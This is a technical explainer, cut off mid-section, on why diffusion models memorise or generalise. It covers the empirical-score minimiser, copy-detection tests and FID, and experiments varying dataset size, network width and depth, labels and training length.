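# What drives memorisation in diffusion models: training time, dataset size and model complexity

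## How diffusion models are trained and why perfect training would only copy

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen generate images; other diffusion models produce video, audio or protein structures. Each learns from a fixed collection of examples called the training set. A model memorises if it generates near-exact copies of those examples. It generalises if its samples are new but could plausibly have come from the same population as the training set, such as realistic images of faces that are not in the training set.

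Researchers have extracted training images from deployed models, so memorisation matters for privacy and copyright. Training a diffusion model means minimising an error whose exact minimum is known, and a model at that minimum would produce only copies of its training data. Yet most working models produce new images, which is a puzzle for theory. How far a model stays from the minimum depends largely on how long it is trained, how many training examples it has and how complex it is.

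### Noising, denoising and generation

Treat a training image y as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Noising adds an independent random number to each entry:

x = y + σε

Here ε is standard Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and σ is the noise level. The image looks grainy at a small σ and is unrecognisable at a large one. Many models also scale down the image's pixel values as the noise grows, which changes the formulas slightly but doesn't affect the argument. A neural network, the denoiser, takes x and σ and outputs an estimate D(x, σ) of the clean image.

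Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise at a large σ. The sampler applies the denoiser, whose first estimate is a blur, and moves x a little way towards that estimate. It then lowers σ and repeats these steps until σ reaches zero. In the simplest version, if σ falls by a tenth, x moves a tenth of the way to the estimate. Each move follows the score, (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², which points in the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable.

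### The training loss and its minimiser

The training loss is the denoiser's average squared error over the n training examples y₁, …, yₙ:

L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖D(yᵢ + σε, σ) − yᵢ‖²

E stands for an average over random noise and noise levels. Ideally, the loss would also be averaged over the whole population, and the denoiser that minimises it would give the population score. In practice, only n examples are available, and the denoiser that minimises the loss over them gives the empirical score instead.

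Suppose that the network could represent any function at all. Then one can pick the best output separately for every noisy point x and noise level σ. Gaussian noise reaches everywhere, so x might have come from any of the training examples, with a likelihood proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²). The part of the loss that concerns x is therefore the sum of ‖D − yᵢ‖² over all examples, each term multiplied by its likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

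D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The best denoiser outputs a weighted mean of the training examples, with more weight on those nearest to x. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) derives this result and shows that the training loss equals the average squared distance between the network's score and the empirical score, plus a constant. Every reduction in the training loss therefore brings the network closer, on average, to this one solution.

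Suppose the solution is applied to two training examples on a line, at −1 and +1, and generation starts at noise level 3 from x = 1.5. The distances to the examples are 0.5 for +1 and 2.5 for −1, so the raw weights are exp(−0.25/18) = 0.986 and exp(−6.25/18) = 0.707, which normalise to 0.583 and 0.417. The denoiser outputs 0.583 − 0.417 ≈ 0.17, close to the examples' plain average of 0. The noise level is then halved, x moves halfway to the output, and the calculation repeats.

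| Noise level σ | Position x | Weight on +1 | Denoiser output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.583 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.677 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.892 | 0.78 |
| 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| 0.1875 | 0.84 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | |

At noise level 0.375, the distances are 0.31 and 1.69, only slightly more unequal than at the start. But the formula now divides the squared distances by 0.28 instead of 18, so the nearer example outweighs the farther one by about 18,000 to one. Each later step moves the value closer to +1. A value such as 0.6 can occur during the process but never as the final output.

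The same happens with many examples in many dimensions. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, proved that a path which follows the empirical score without added randomness either converges to a training example or ends on a boundary equally far from two or more of them. In the example above, a path that starts at exactly x = 0 would stay there because both weights remain one half. The researchers conjecture that a random start has no chance of ending on such a boundary, and their simulations are consistent with this.

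Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) observed this in real networks in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*. They trained large networks on small image sets, including one of 2,000 pictures of pandas and seashores. During generation, each image first settled into one of the two classes. Later it was drawn towards a single training picture, after which its nearest neighbour in the training set stopped changing. They call this second event the collapse.

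### How much data would make copying harmless

Above the noise level at which the collapse occurs, the empirical and population scores practically agree. Enough data would push that level down until it no longer mattered. For data in Gaussian clusters, Biroli and colleagues calculated when the collapse comes; converted to the notation used here, their result is

collapse noise level = v / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

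where v is the standard deviation within a cluster. Bringing the level down to a tenth of v requires n^(2/d) = 101, or roughly n = 10^d. For greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 1,024, and n would have more than a thousand digits. The reason is geometric. Noise spreads each example over a ball, and together the balls must cover the region that the data occupy. Halving their radius divides the volume of each by 2^d, and only a matching increase in n makes up for it.

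The minimiser stops being a problem only if the number of training examples, n, grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, d. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training set then approximates the population so closely that copying and generalising amount to the same thing. If n grows only as a power of d, the two stay a fixed distance apart. The relevant dimension may be smaller than the pixel count, because natural images fill only a thin part of pixel space. For data on a k-dimensional surface, the error in estimating the distribution shrinks as n^(−1/k), a known rate cited in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He). Even with k = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as much data.

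No real dataset comes near such sizes, yet copying disappears at modest ones, so trained networks cannot be reaching the minimiser. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this mismatch between theory and practice. Gu and colleagues name two possible reasons for it: the network may be unable to represent the minimiser, or training may fail to find it.

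Imperfect training does not by itself produce good new images. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) built a two-dimensional model with adjustable error by replacing each training point with a small Gaussian cloud. Its samples are training points with random shifts. Baptista and colleagues likewise describe a score function with a small error that yields only blurred training data. A network that generalises has to deviate from the empirical score in a way that keeps it close to the population score.

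### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model predicts a label, such as "cat", from an input. Large networks can fit every label in their training set and still predict well on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Gu and colleagues cite an image classifier with under 25 million parameters that can almost memorise the 1.28 million images of ImageNet.

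Fitting n labels fixes a classifier's output at only n inputs, so the fitted function can still be sensible elsewhere. The denoising loss leaves no such freedom, because its noisy inputs cover the whole space and its minimiser determines the output at each of them. Marion and Wu (2026) note in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the loss cannot reach zero, since the same noisy input can come from several examples. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues concluded from their experiments that memorisation and generalisation exclude each other in diffusion models, and later proofs show that exact fitting does harm.

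### Networks, steps and losses

Most of the experiments use a U-Net, a network that passes an image through layers of falling resolution and then back up to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Each layer holds W filtered versions of the image, called channels, and W is the network's width. The network has p trainable numbers, called parameters. Every incoming channel connects to every outgoing one, so doubling the width roughly quadruples p. The U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues, for example, have widths of 16, 32 and 64 and about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Adding layers increases p only in proportion to the number of layers.

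A training step measures the loss on a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters once. A pass, or epoch, uses every training example once. With batches of 512 images, a pass over 32,768 images takes 64 steps and a pass over 1,024 images takes two. Two models trained for the same number of steps can therefore differ widely in how often they have processed each image.

Researchers also track the test loss, which is the denoising error on images kept out of the training set. For a network at the population score, training and test loss differ only by chance. As the network moves towards the empirical score, its training loss keeps falling and its test loss rises. Kaiser and Kollmann found that the gap between the two losses was concentrated at intermediate noise levels in networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their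 two-dimensional model suggests why the gap is smaller at other noise levels. At high noise, the denoiser returns nearly the same average for any input. At very low noise, an imperfect denoiser returns its input almost unchanged, which is about right for both training and test images.

### Testing samples for copies

Test loss is a poor guide to how generated images look, so most studies also examine the samples. Marion and Wu distinguish two properties that are often both called "generalisation". Novelty is the absence of copying, and fidelity is the quality of the samples and their agreement with the population. Samples can have one without the other, since pure noise is perfectly novel and copies of the training data have high fidelity.

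The most common test for copies comes from Yoon and colleagues. It measures the pixel-by-pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images, and counts the image as a copy if the first distance is less than one third of the second. A new image is usually about equally far from both, so the ratio of the distances is near one, while a copy is very close to a single training image. Gu and colleagues adopted the threshold because it matches human judgement well, and it remains in use in late 2026, for example in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026). The memorisation ratio is the share of generated images that count as copies.

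The ratio can't detect a perfect copy of a picture that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both and so counts as new. CIFAR-10 contains many such duplicates. Pixel distance can also miss a copy that has shifted slightly or changed colour.

A second test compares features instead of pixels. A network built for copy detection, usually SSCD, turns each image into a feature vector (a list of numbers). The test computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, at most one) between a generated image and every training image, and counts the generated image as a copy if the highest value exceeds a threshold. Marion and Wu set the threshold at 0.6. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of embryo images, uses 0.85. Buchanan and colleagues call all such measures heuristic,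 since the result depends on what the chosen features capture. Memorisation ratios from studies that use different tests are not directly comparable.

Automated scores meant to detect memorisation without searching for individual copies have done worse. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) computed two of these scores against the training images and then against test images, which the models could not have memorised, and got nearly the same values. They recommend searching for copies directly, with a calibrated distance.

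### Why FID cannot tell copies from new images

For fidelity the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones, often 50,000 of each, through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features per image. From these it takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

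where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. Nothing in the formula refers to individual images. A model that replays its training set reproduces the mean and covariance of that set, and these lie close to those of any other large sample from the same population.

Computing FID against test images does not reveal copying. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, scored the training set itself as if it were a model's output. Its FID against test images was 5.63, better than the 38.6 of a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. They explain that any measure that can be estimated from m samples can hardly distinguish a good model from a list of m² stored samples, because m random draws from the list will seldom include a repeat. Marion and Wu found that FID against training images and FID against test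 images stayed almost identical during training, even as their model shifted to copying.

Choosing models by FID can favour copying. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analysed 500 legitimate entries to a large competition and found that models with better FID also produced samples closer to the training images. Some correlation is expected because any good model should produce images that resemble real ones.

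FID can worsen when a model copies a training set too small to represent the population's variety. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the FID of a model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images improved until copying began, then slowly worsened as the samples lost diversity. But FID can also rate a model that only copies above one trained on just enough data to stop copying. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compares models across dataset sizes. While the models copy, FID improves with more data because more copies cover more of the population. Just past the dataset size at which copying stops, FID worsens over a range of sizes because the samples are new but blurred.

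## Varying dataset size, network size and training length on CIFAR-10

Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2023 that diffusion models generalise when they fail to memorise. On this hypothesis, a model produces new images because its training set is too large for a network of its width to reproduce, so a smaller training set or a wider network should lead to copying. They also suggested that memorisation might differ between classes, so that one model could copy training images of ships but generate new images of dogs.

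Gu and colleagues wanted to find the point at which diffusion models switch from copying training images to generating new ones, and what shifts that point. They varied dataset size, network size and training length, and describe their analysis as much more thorough than the earlier one. They ran the experiments in 2023 and published the final version in 2025.

### Fewer images and longer training

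They began with EDM, a widely used image generator from 2022 with about 56 million parameters, and trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They turned off data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped or shifted versions of each image, because it would make it unclear what counts as a copy. To measure copying, they generated 10,000 images and applied the one-third distance test. The memorisation ratio was zero throughout training.

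Gu and colleagues suspected that EDM lacked the capacity to memorise 50,000 images, so they trained it on smaller random subsets for its usual 4,000 passes. The memorisation ratio stayed close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 images. Copies appeared when the subset had 5,000 or 2,000 images, though the plotted ratios reach only about 16%.

After ten times as many passes (40,000), more than 90% of the samples from a model trained on 1,000 images were copies, whereas only a small share were copies when the model was trained on 5,000 images. Gu and colleagues kept to 40,000 passes in most of their later experiments and made the network shallower, with two residual blocks at each resolution instead of four. (A residual block is a group of layers whose output is added to its input.) For this basic model, the share of samples that were copies was 92% at 1,000 images, 61% at 2,000, 35% at 3,000, 17%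 at 4,000 and 9% at 5,000. Each figure is the highest reached during training.

### Effective model memorisation

To compare one configuration with another, Gu and colleagues defined a single number, the effective model memorisation or EMM. It is the largest training set at which the model still behaves almost like the minimiser of its loss:

EMM = max { n : E[R(n)] ≥ 1 − ε }

R(n) is the memorisation ratio after training on n images, and E averages over random choices of those images. With ε set to 0.1, the EMM is the largest n at which at least 90% of samples are copies. The definition assumes that removing images from a training set never lowers the ratio.

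An exact value would take far too many training runs. Instead, they trained at a handful of sizes, found two neighbouring sizes with ratios on either side of 90%, and interpolated. For the basic model those sizes are 1,000 and 2,000. A straight line between the two ratios crosses 90% at

1,000 + 1,000 × (92.09 − 90) / (92.09 − 60.93) ≈ 1,070

and Gu and colleagues give the EMM as approximately 1,000.

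The 90% cut-off is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but a stricter one lowers every EMM without changing their conclusions about resolution, width and labels. The EMM marks where near-total copying ends, and a model trained on far more images can still copy. At 5,000 images, about five times its EMM, the basic model still copies in one sample out of eleven.

Gu and colleagues ran most configurations only once. In the two they repeated with three random seeds, the ratio varied by less than 0.2 percentage points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the large differences below. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the comparisons using the average distance from a sample to its nearest training image, a measure that needs no threshold.

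### Wider networks copy more, deeper ones not always

Gu and colleagues changed the network's size in two ways. First they widened it, raising the base number of channels from 128 to 192, 256 and 320. The EMM rose at every step, from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. The widest network has about 219 million parameters, and the narrowest should have about 35 million, since the parameter count grows with the square of the width. A network with roughly six times the parameters therefore memorised about five times as many images.

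Then they held the width at 128 and increased the number of residual blocks per resolution from two to twelve. The EMM rose up to about six blocks and then fell. With twelve blocks, the network has about 138 million parameters, but its EMM is only between 1,000 and 2,000 images, so parameter count alone predicts the EMM badly. In further runs at 2,000 images, wider networks consistently copied more throughout training, while some deeper networks copied less than shallower ones throughout. At a width of 256, the memorisation ratio had several peaks as depth increased.

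The fall is more likely to come from the difficulty of finding the minimiser when training a very deep network than from a lack of capacity. A residual block passes its input on unchanged if its layers output zero, so a network with twelve blocks can in principle represent roughly anything that one with six can. Gu and colleagues also report that training may fail altogether with still more depth. The EMM therefore measures how much a network memorises under a particular training procedure, which may be much less than it could memorise.

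Other work supports the width result. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat diffusion models as associative memories, systems that store patterns and recall them from damaged versions. They expect a stage between copying and generalising in which the model repeatedly produces certain images that are not in the training set, called "spurious" samples. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) extends their work to networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, the spurious samples appeared at 2,568 training images with a smaller network and 5,862 with a larger one. On photographs of churches, the figures were 4,862 and 6,086. Larger networks therefore continue to memorise at larger dataset sizes, although how much larger depends on the data.

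### Resolution and variety of the images

Smaller images are much easier to memorise. Gu and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 without changing the network. They did the same with FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 face photographs, starting from 64 by 64 pixels.

| Image side in pixels | EMM on CIFAR-10 | EMM on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | | 500 to 1,000 |
| 32 | about 1,000 | close to 4,000 |
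| 16 | just over 4,000 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| 8 | about 8,000 | |

Shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 16 pixels wide cuts the values in each image from 3,072 to 768 and raises the EMM about fourfold, so the network memorises about three million pixel values in both cases. At 8 pixels, the total is only half as large. Copying also declines slowly beyond the threshold for these smallest images, and a model trained on 16,000 of them still copied in more than 60% of its samples.

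The variety of the training images matters less. At a fixed n, drawing them from more of the ten CIFAR-10 classes slightly reduced copying. With 1,000 images, the ratio was 94.6% for two classes and 92.3% for five. Mixing ImageNet dog images, which cover many more breeds, into the CIFAR-10 dog images also lowered the EMM only slightly.

These comparisons are between whole training sets, but differences within one set can be larger. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applied the one-third test to each class in models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that how thinly a class's images are spread predicts how much the model memorises that class. This fits the suggestion by Yoon and colleagues that one model can memorise some classes and generalise on others. A single memorisation ratio can therefore hide differences in risk between classes.

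### Details of the network

The denoiser receives the noise level as a list of numbers called the time embedding. The basic model computes this embedding with a fixed set of sines and cosines. Gu and colleagues found that replacing these with waves of random frequency, known as random Fourier features, markedly reduced copying on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, but they offer no explanation.

They also removed skip connections, the U-Net's shortcuts. The basic model has nine, three at each of its resolutions. With 1,000 training images, keeping just one was enough to hold the ratio above 90%, if it was at the full 32 by 32 resolution. Removing one or two connections at any resolution also left the ratio above 90%, and it fell below only when they removed all three at full resolution. An exact copy has to match its original pixel by pixel, which may be why the shortcuts at full resolution matter most.

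When trained on the same 1,000 images, NCSN++, another U-Net design of the same family, produced copies in only about 45% of its samples, compared with more than 90% for the basic model. Design choices that barely change the parameter count can therefore halve the amount of copying. Batch size had a smaller effect, and larger batches led to slightly more copying.

### Weight decay can stop copying without producing good images

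Weight decay, a standard way to keep networks from overfitting, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The basic model uses none. Gu and colleagues added increasing amounts and recorded the memorisation ratio and the FID, which they computed against the training images.

| Weight decay | Copies, n = 1,000 | FID, n = 1,000 | Copies, n = 2,000 | FID, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
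| 0 | 92.1% | 8.0 | 60.9% | 14.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.1% | 9.4 | 58.4% | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 13.5 | 35.9% | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 41.1 | 0.03% | 51.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 63.8 | 0% | 48.2 |

Mild decay makes little difference. At 0.05, copying from 2,000 images all but disappears, but the FID more than triples. Some increase is expected when copying falls, because copies lower the FID when it is measured against the training images. But the first large drop in copying, from 61% to 36%, raised the FID by fewer than three points, while the next drop raised it by almost 35, which suggests that the images were damaged.

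Failing to memorise is therefore not enough for generalisation. For the hypothesis of Yoon and colleagues to hold, the network must also still be able to learn what the images have in common. A larger training set can stop copying without harming this ability, because it leaves the network's flexibility unchanged and gives it more images to learn from.

Conversely, image quality can change with little change in memorisation. Most diffusion models generate with a running average of their recent parameters instead of the latest values. Removing the average raised the FID at 2,000 images from 14.4 to 22.4, but only lowered the memorisation ratio from 60.9% to 59.2%.

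### Random labels trigger copying

Many diffusion models receive a label along with the noisy image, so that users can ask for a particular class. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found more copying with labels than without. To test their initial hypothesis that this was because labels carry useful information about the images, they replaced the true labels with random, uninformative ones. The model copied about as much as before.

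Memorisation depends on how many images share a label. With 5,000 images and a single label, about 10% of samples were copies, much as with no labels. With 1,000 random labels, or five images per label on average, over 90% were copies. Similarly, with 2,000 FFHQ faces, the share of copies rose from about 20% with one label to over 90% with 400 labels, again five images per label.

In the extreme case, every image has a label of its own. The table gives the memorisation ratios of the basic model on CIFAR-10.

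| Training images | No labels | Ten true labels | One label per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| 2,000 | 60.9% | 79.5% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 34.6% | 55.6% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 17.1% | 37.6% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 9.0% | 23.0% | 99.7% |

Trained on all 50,000 images without labels, EDM produced no copies even after 12,000 passes, three times its usual training. When each image had its own label, more than 65% of the model's samples were copies after the same number of passes.

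The formula for the minimiser shows why labels have this effect. With labels, the weighted mean covers only the images that carry the requested label c:

D(x, σ, c) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, summed over the images i with label c

The weights are as before, except that they now add up to one over the images with the same label. If only one image has the label c, its weight is one and the formula reduces to D(x, σ, c) = y_c, which doesn't depend on the noisy input x. A network trained with a unique label for each image therefore only has to associate each label with a fixed picture, while a network trained without labels has to produce a different output in each region of a 3,072-dimensional space, with borders between regions that sharpen as the noise falls.

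Labels don't divide a network into independent parts, though. With 5,000 images and ten true labels, each class has about 500 images. A separate unlabelled model for each class would be well below the threshold of 1,000 images, and over 90% of its samples would be copies, compared with 23% for the shared network. True labels gave a lower FID than random ones, which leads Gu and colleagues to suggest that having similar images under one label helps the network model each class better.

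Kaiser and Kollmann compared the denoising error on training images and held-out images instead of counting copies. They grouped the CIFAR-10 images by visual similarity into varying numbers of classes and retrained EDM on each grouping. The gap between the two errors grew with the number of classes. The effect was strongest at high noise and vanished at low noise. At high noise, the input hardly reveals which image it came from, so a label can supply the missing information, but at low noise the input already identifies the image.

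These tests used only labels that appeared in training. A text-to-image model is trained on captions that are often unique to one image, but users also give it prompts that were not in its training data. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) treats that situation as a separate theoretical problem and cautions that results for ordinary class labels may not carry over. The label effect does extend to text. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, prompts with class names led to more copying than one prompt shared by every image.

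### What a fixed number of passes shows about capacity

Gu and colleagues kept the number of passes constant across dataset sizes, so their models processed each image equally often, but larger datasets required more training steps. With batches of 512, 40,000 passes take about 78,000 steps for 1,000 images and about 390,000 for 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 images had five times as many updates and still copied far less, so more frequent repetition of each image does not explain why models trained on smaller datasets copied more.

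The opposite design holds the number of training steps constant, so each image in a smaller set is repeated more often. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) reports such a test on subsets of CIFAR-10, using a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image instead of removing Gaussian noise. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, and copying increased as the training set shrank, as it did under the other design.

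The threshold depends on training length. A low ratio after 40,000 passes may reflect either a limit of the network or too little training, and the EMM does not distinguish between the two. Marion and Wu class the work of Yoon and of Gu among capacity-based explanations, and object that standard networks have the capacity to memorise their training data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* also attributes to Yoon and colleagues the view that only models too small to memorise can generalise, and counters it with much larger models that generalise first and copy their training data later.

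The experiment with one label per image supports part of this objection. If the labels are sampled evenly, a ratio of 65% means that EDM can reproduce roughly two thirds of CIFAR-10 when given the images' labels. Apart from some extra parameters in the layer that processes the labels, this network is almost the same as the one that copied nothing, so storing the images was probably not the obstacle. Selecting the right image from a noisy input at every noise level is harder, and the zero ratio does not show whether EDM could ever learn to do that for 50,000 images.

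A simple delay does not explain the absence of copies from 50,000 images either. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of steps before copying begins is proportional to the dataset size, n, so at a fixed batch size copying should begin after the same number of passes for every dataset. EDM produced copies from 5,000 images within 4,000 passes, so by this rule it should have begun to copy from 50,000 images well before pass 12,000. Copying may have begun but been too rare to show up among 10,000 samples, since Marion and Wu observed that it spreads more slowly through a larger dataset. Alternatively, the dataset may have been too large for the model to overfit at all. Bonnaire and colleagues also report that above a certain n, which depends on the model, overfitting disappears even with unlimited training.

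Much longer runs can help to separate the two. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) compares networks of different widths on the same kind of artificial data. A network of width 4,096 memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000 passes, 25 times as many.

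## Training two models on different images to see when they agree

A memorisation ratio of zero does not show that a model's images follow the population distribution. Another test is to train the same network separately on two sets with no images in common, then generate from both models starting with the same noise. If each model produces an image close to one in its own training set, both have memorised. If both produce the same image, it can't depend much on which set a model was trained on.

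Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They first removed near-duplicates, because a picture in both sets could make two memorising models agree.

### What agreement measures

Let D₁ and D₂ be the two trained denoisers and D̄ the average denoiser over all possible training sets of the same size. Each network differs from D̄ by an amount that depends on its own images. D̄ cancels when one network's output is subtracted from the other's, and for independent training sets this leaves

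E‖D₁ − D₂‖² = 2 E‖D − D̄‖²

The right-hand side is twice the variance, which measures how much the trained denoiser depends on the choice of training images. It does not include the bias, which is the distance from D̄ to the best denoiser for the population, so two networks that return the same blur for every input would agree perfectly despite denoising badly.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and acknowledge that this leaves out bias. They treat the quality of generated images as a rough sign that bias is low.

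### Copying at 100 images, agreement at 100,000

Both networks were U-Nets with 7.6 million parameters, trained on separate sets of 1 to 100,000 face images of 80 by 80 pixels, with 1,000 passes through the set each time. With up to 100 images, each network produced near-copies of images in its own set. With 1,000, the samples still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any image in either training set.

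The denoising errors also changed as the training set grew. A network trained on one or ten faces denoised those faces very well and all others badly. At 100,000 images, the errors on training and test faces matched at every noise level. A dataset of that size is large but realistic, whereas the exact minimiser of the training loss would need an unrealistically large one before its memorisation stopped mattering.

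The two networks did not always agree, even with 100,000 training images. In one case they produced different faces from the same noise, and their paths separated about halfway through generation. Kadkhodaie and colleagues connect this to the instabilities that Biroli and colleagues predicted, where a small difference determines which way a sample goes.

The pattern held for photographs of bedrooms, except that networks trained on 100 images produced patchworks of several training pictures, which a test based on the nearest single image could easily miss. It also held for a much smaller network of a different design, with 700,000 parameters and no changes of resolution. Two such networks agreed after each was trained on 20,000 bedroom images at 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset size at which agreement appears therefore depends on the network and the images.

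Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that larger images needed more data before training and test errors converged, while Gu and colleagues found that copying stops with fewer training images when the images are larger. These results seem to conflict because Gu's team kept the network fixed, whereas Kadkhodaie's team gave it roughly four times the parameters each time they doubled the image's side. A larger image is harder to memorise with the same network, and a larger network offsets that difficulty.

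### What the networks learn instead of copies

To see what the two networks had in common, the researchers examined how a denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. Their networks have no additive constants, so for a noisy image x the output can be written as

D(x) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨x, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The eₖ are patterns the size of the image, and ⟨x, eₖ⟩ is the strength of pattern k in x. The denoiser splits x into these patterns, multiplies the strength of each by a factor λₖ, and adds the scaled patterns together. If a pattern has strength c in the clean image, the best factor is c²/(c² + σ²). A pattern three times as strong as the noise (c = 3σ) keeps 90% of its strength, and one a third as strong as the noise keeps 10%. Denoising works well if a few strong patterns make up most of the image.

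The patterns change with the image. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, they were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, and suggest that networks favour it whatever the data. They tested this on three kinds of artificial image:

- For smooth regions separated by smooth contours, mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are close to optimal. The networks reached the best possible rate at which error falls with the noise.
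- For plain disks that vary in position, size and brightness, the best denoiser at low noise needs only five patterns. The network found these five but also kept some waves, which let extra noise through.
- For faces with their pixels shuffled in the same way every time, no information is lost, and a perfect denoiser would do equally well. The network did far worse, and its patterns, once unshuffled, were a noisier version of those it learns from ordinary faces.

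The disks show the network's preference most clearly, because it used the extra waves even though they did not help. Photographs suit this preference, which is why 100,000 faces are enough. The disks also show the limit of the agreement test, because two networks trained on them could agree on the same inferior solution. Convolution, which applies the same small filters all over the image, probably accounts for the waves, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues could not say exactly how the waves come to follow the contours.

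### Agreement between models trained on the same images

Agreement between two models is informative only if their training sets differ, because models trained on the same data often produce similar images anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested such models in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They started pairs of models from 10,000 identical noise samples, used samplers that add no further noise, and counted how often the two images had an SSCD similarity above 0.6. Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer (a design without the U-Net's convolutional layers), every pair matched in at least 70% of cases. Older kinds of image generator showed no such consistency.

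Models trained on the same images agreed most closely on the smallest and largest training sets. On small sets they agreed because all of them came close to the empirical score, and their images also matched those from the exact formula for the minimiser. Agreement fell as the training set grew, then returned once the models were producing new images. Two memorising models therefore agree when they share a training set, but would disagree if trained on separate ones.

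Zhang and colleagues also ran a test relevant to bias. They generated 50,000 images with a trained model and used them to train a second model of the same design. The true distribution is known in this case, because it is the distribution of images the first model generates. The two models matched in 80% of cases, so the second had largely learned the distribution its training images came from. This result may overstate how well the method works, because images made by one network should be easy for a network of the same kind to learn.

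### Following two models through training

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared their networks only at the end of training, but Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, repeated the test at many points during training. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces for 262,144 steps, or about 16,000 passes through the data. At each checkpoint they gave both models the same starting noise and the same random noise during generation, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting images.

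Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. The similarity started to fall when memorisation began and kept falling for the rest of training, while each model's images moved closer to its own training set.

The new experiment suggests that networks trained on a thousand or so faces can first learn something that does not depend on their particular images, then lose it with further training. The disagreement seen at the end of training may not mean, then, that they had too little data to learn anything but those faces. The dataset size at which Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw agreement is therefore partly a result of their choice to train for 1,000 passes, and two networks stopped earlier might have agreed with far fewer images.

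However, agreement early in training is weaker evidence than agreement later. Networks that have barely begun training may agree because both have learned only what an average face looks like, and cosine similarity does not measure image quality. Favero and colleagues have better evidence from CIFAR-10, where image quality kept improving until about the time copying began.

Training time is also unlikely to explain all of the earlier result. If memorisation time grows in proportion to n, as Favero and colleagues also report, networks trained on 1,000 and 100,000 faces should have been about equally far into memorisation after the same number of passes over the training set. Yet the network trained on 100,000 faces had the same error on training and test images. With 7.6 million parameters, it may have been too small to fit that many faces.

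### Spurious samples between copying and generalising

What do models produce when they have stopped copying but do not yet generalise? The spurious samples that Pham and colleagues predicted follow from how associative memories work. Each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley in an energy landscape, and recall means moving downhill. The exact minimiser of the diffusion loss corresponds to the landscape

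E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²)

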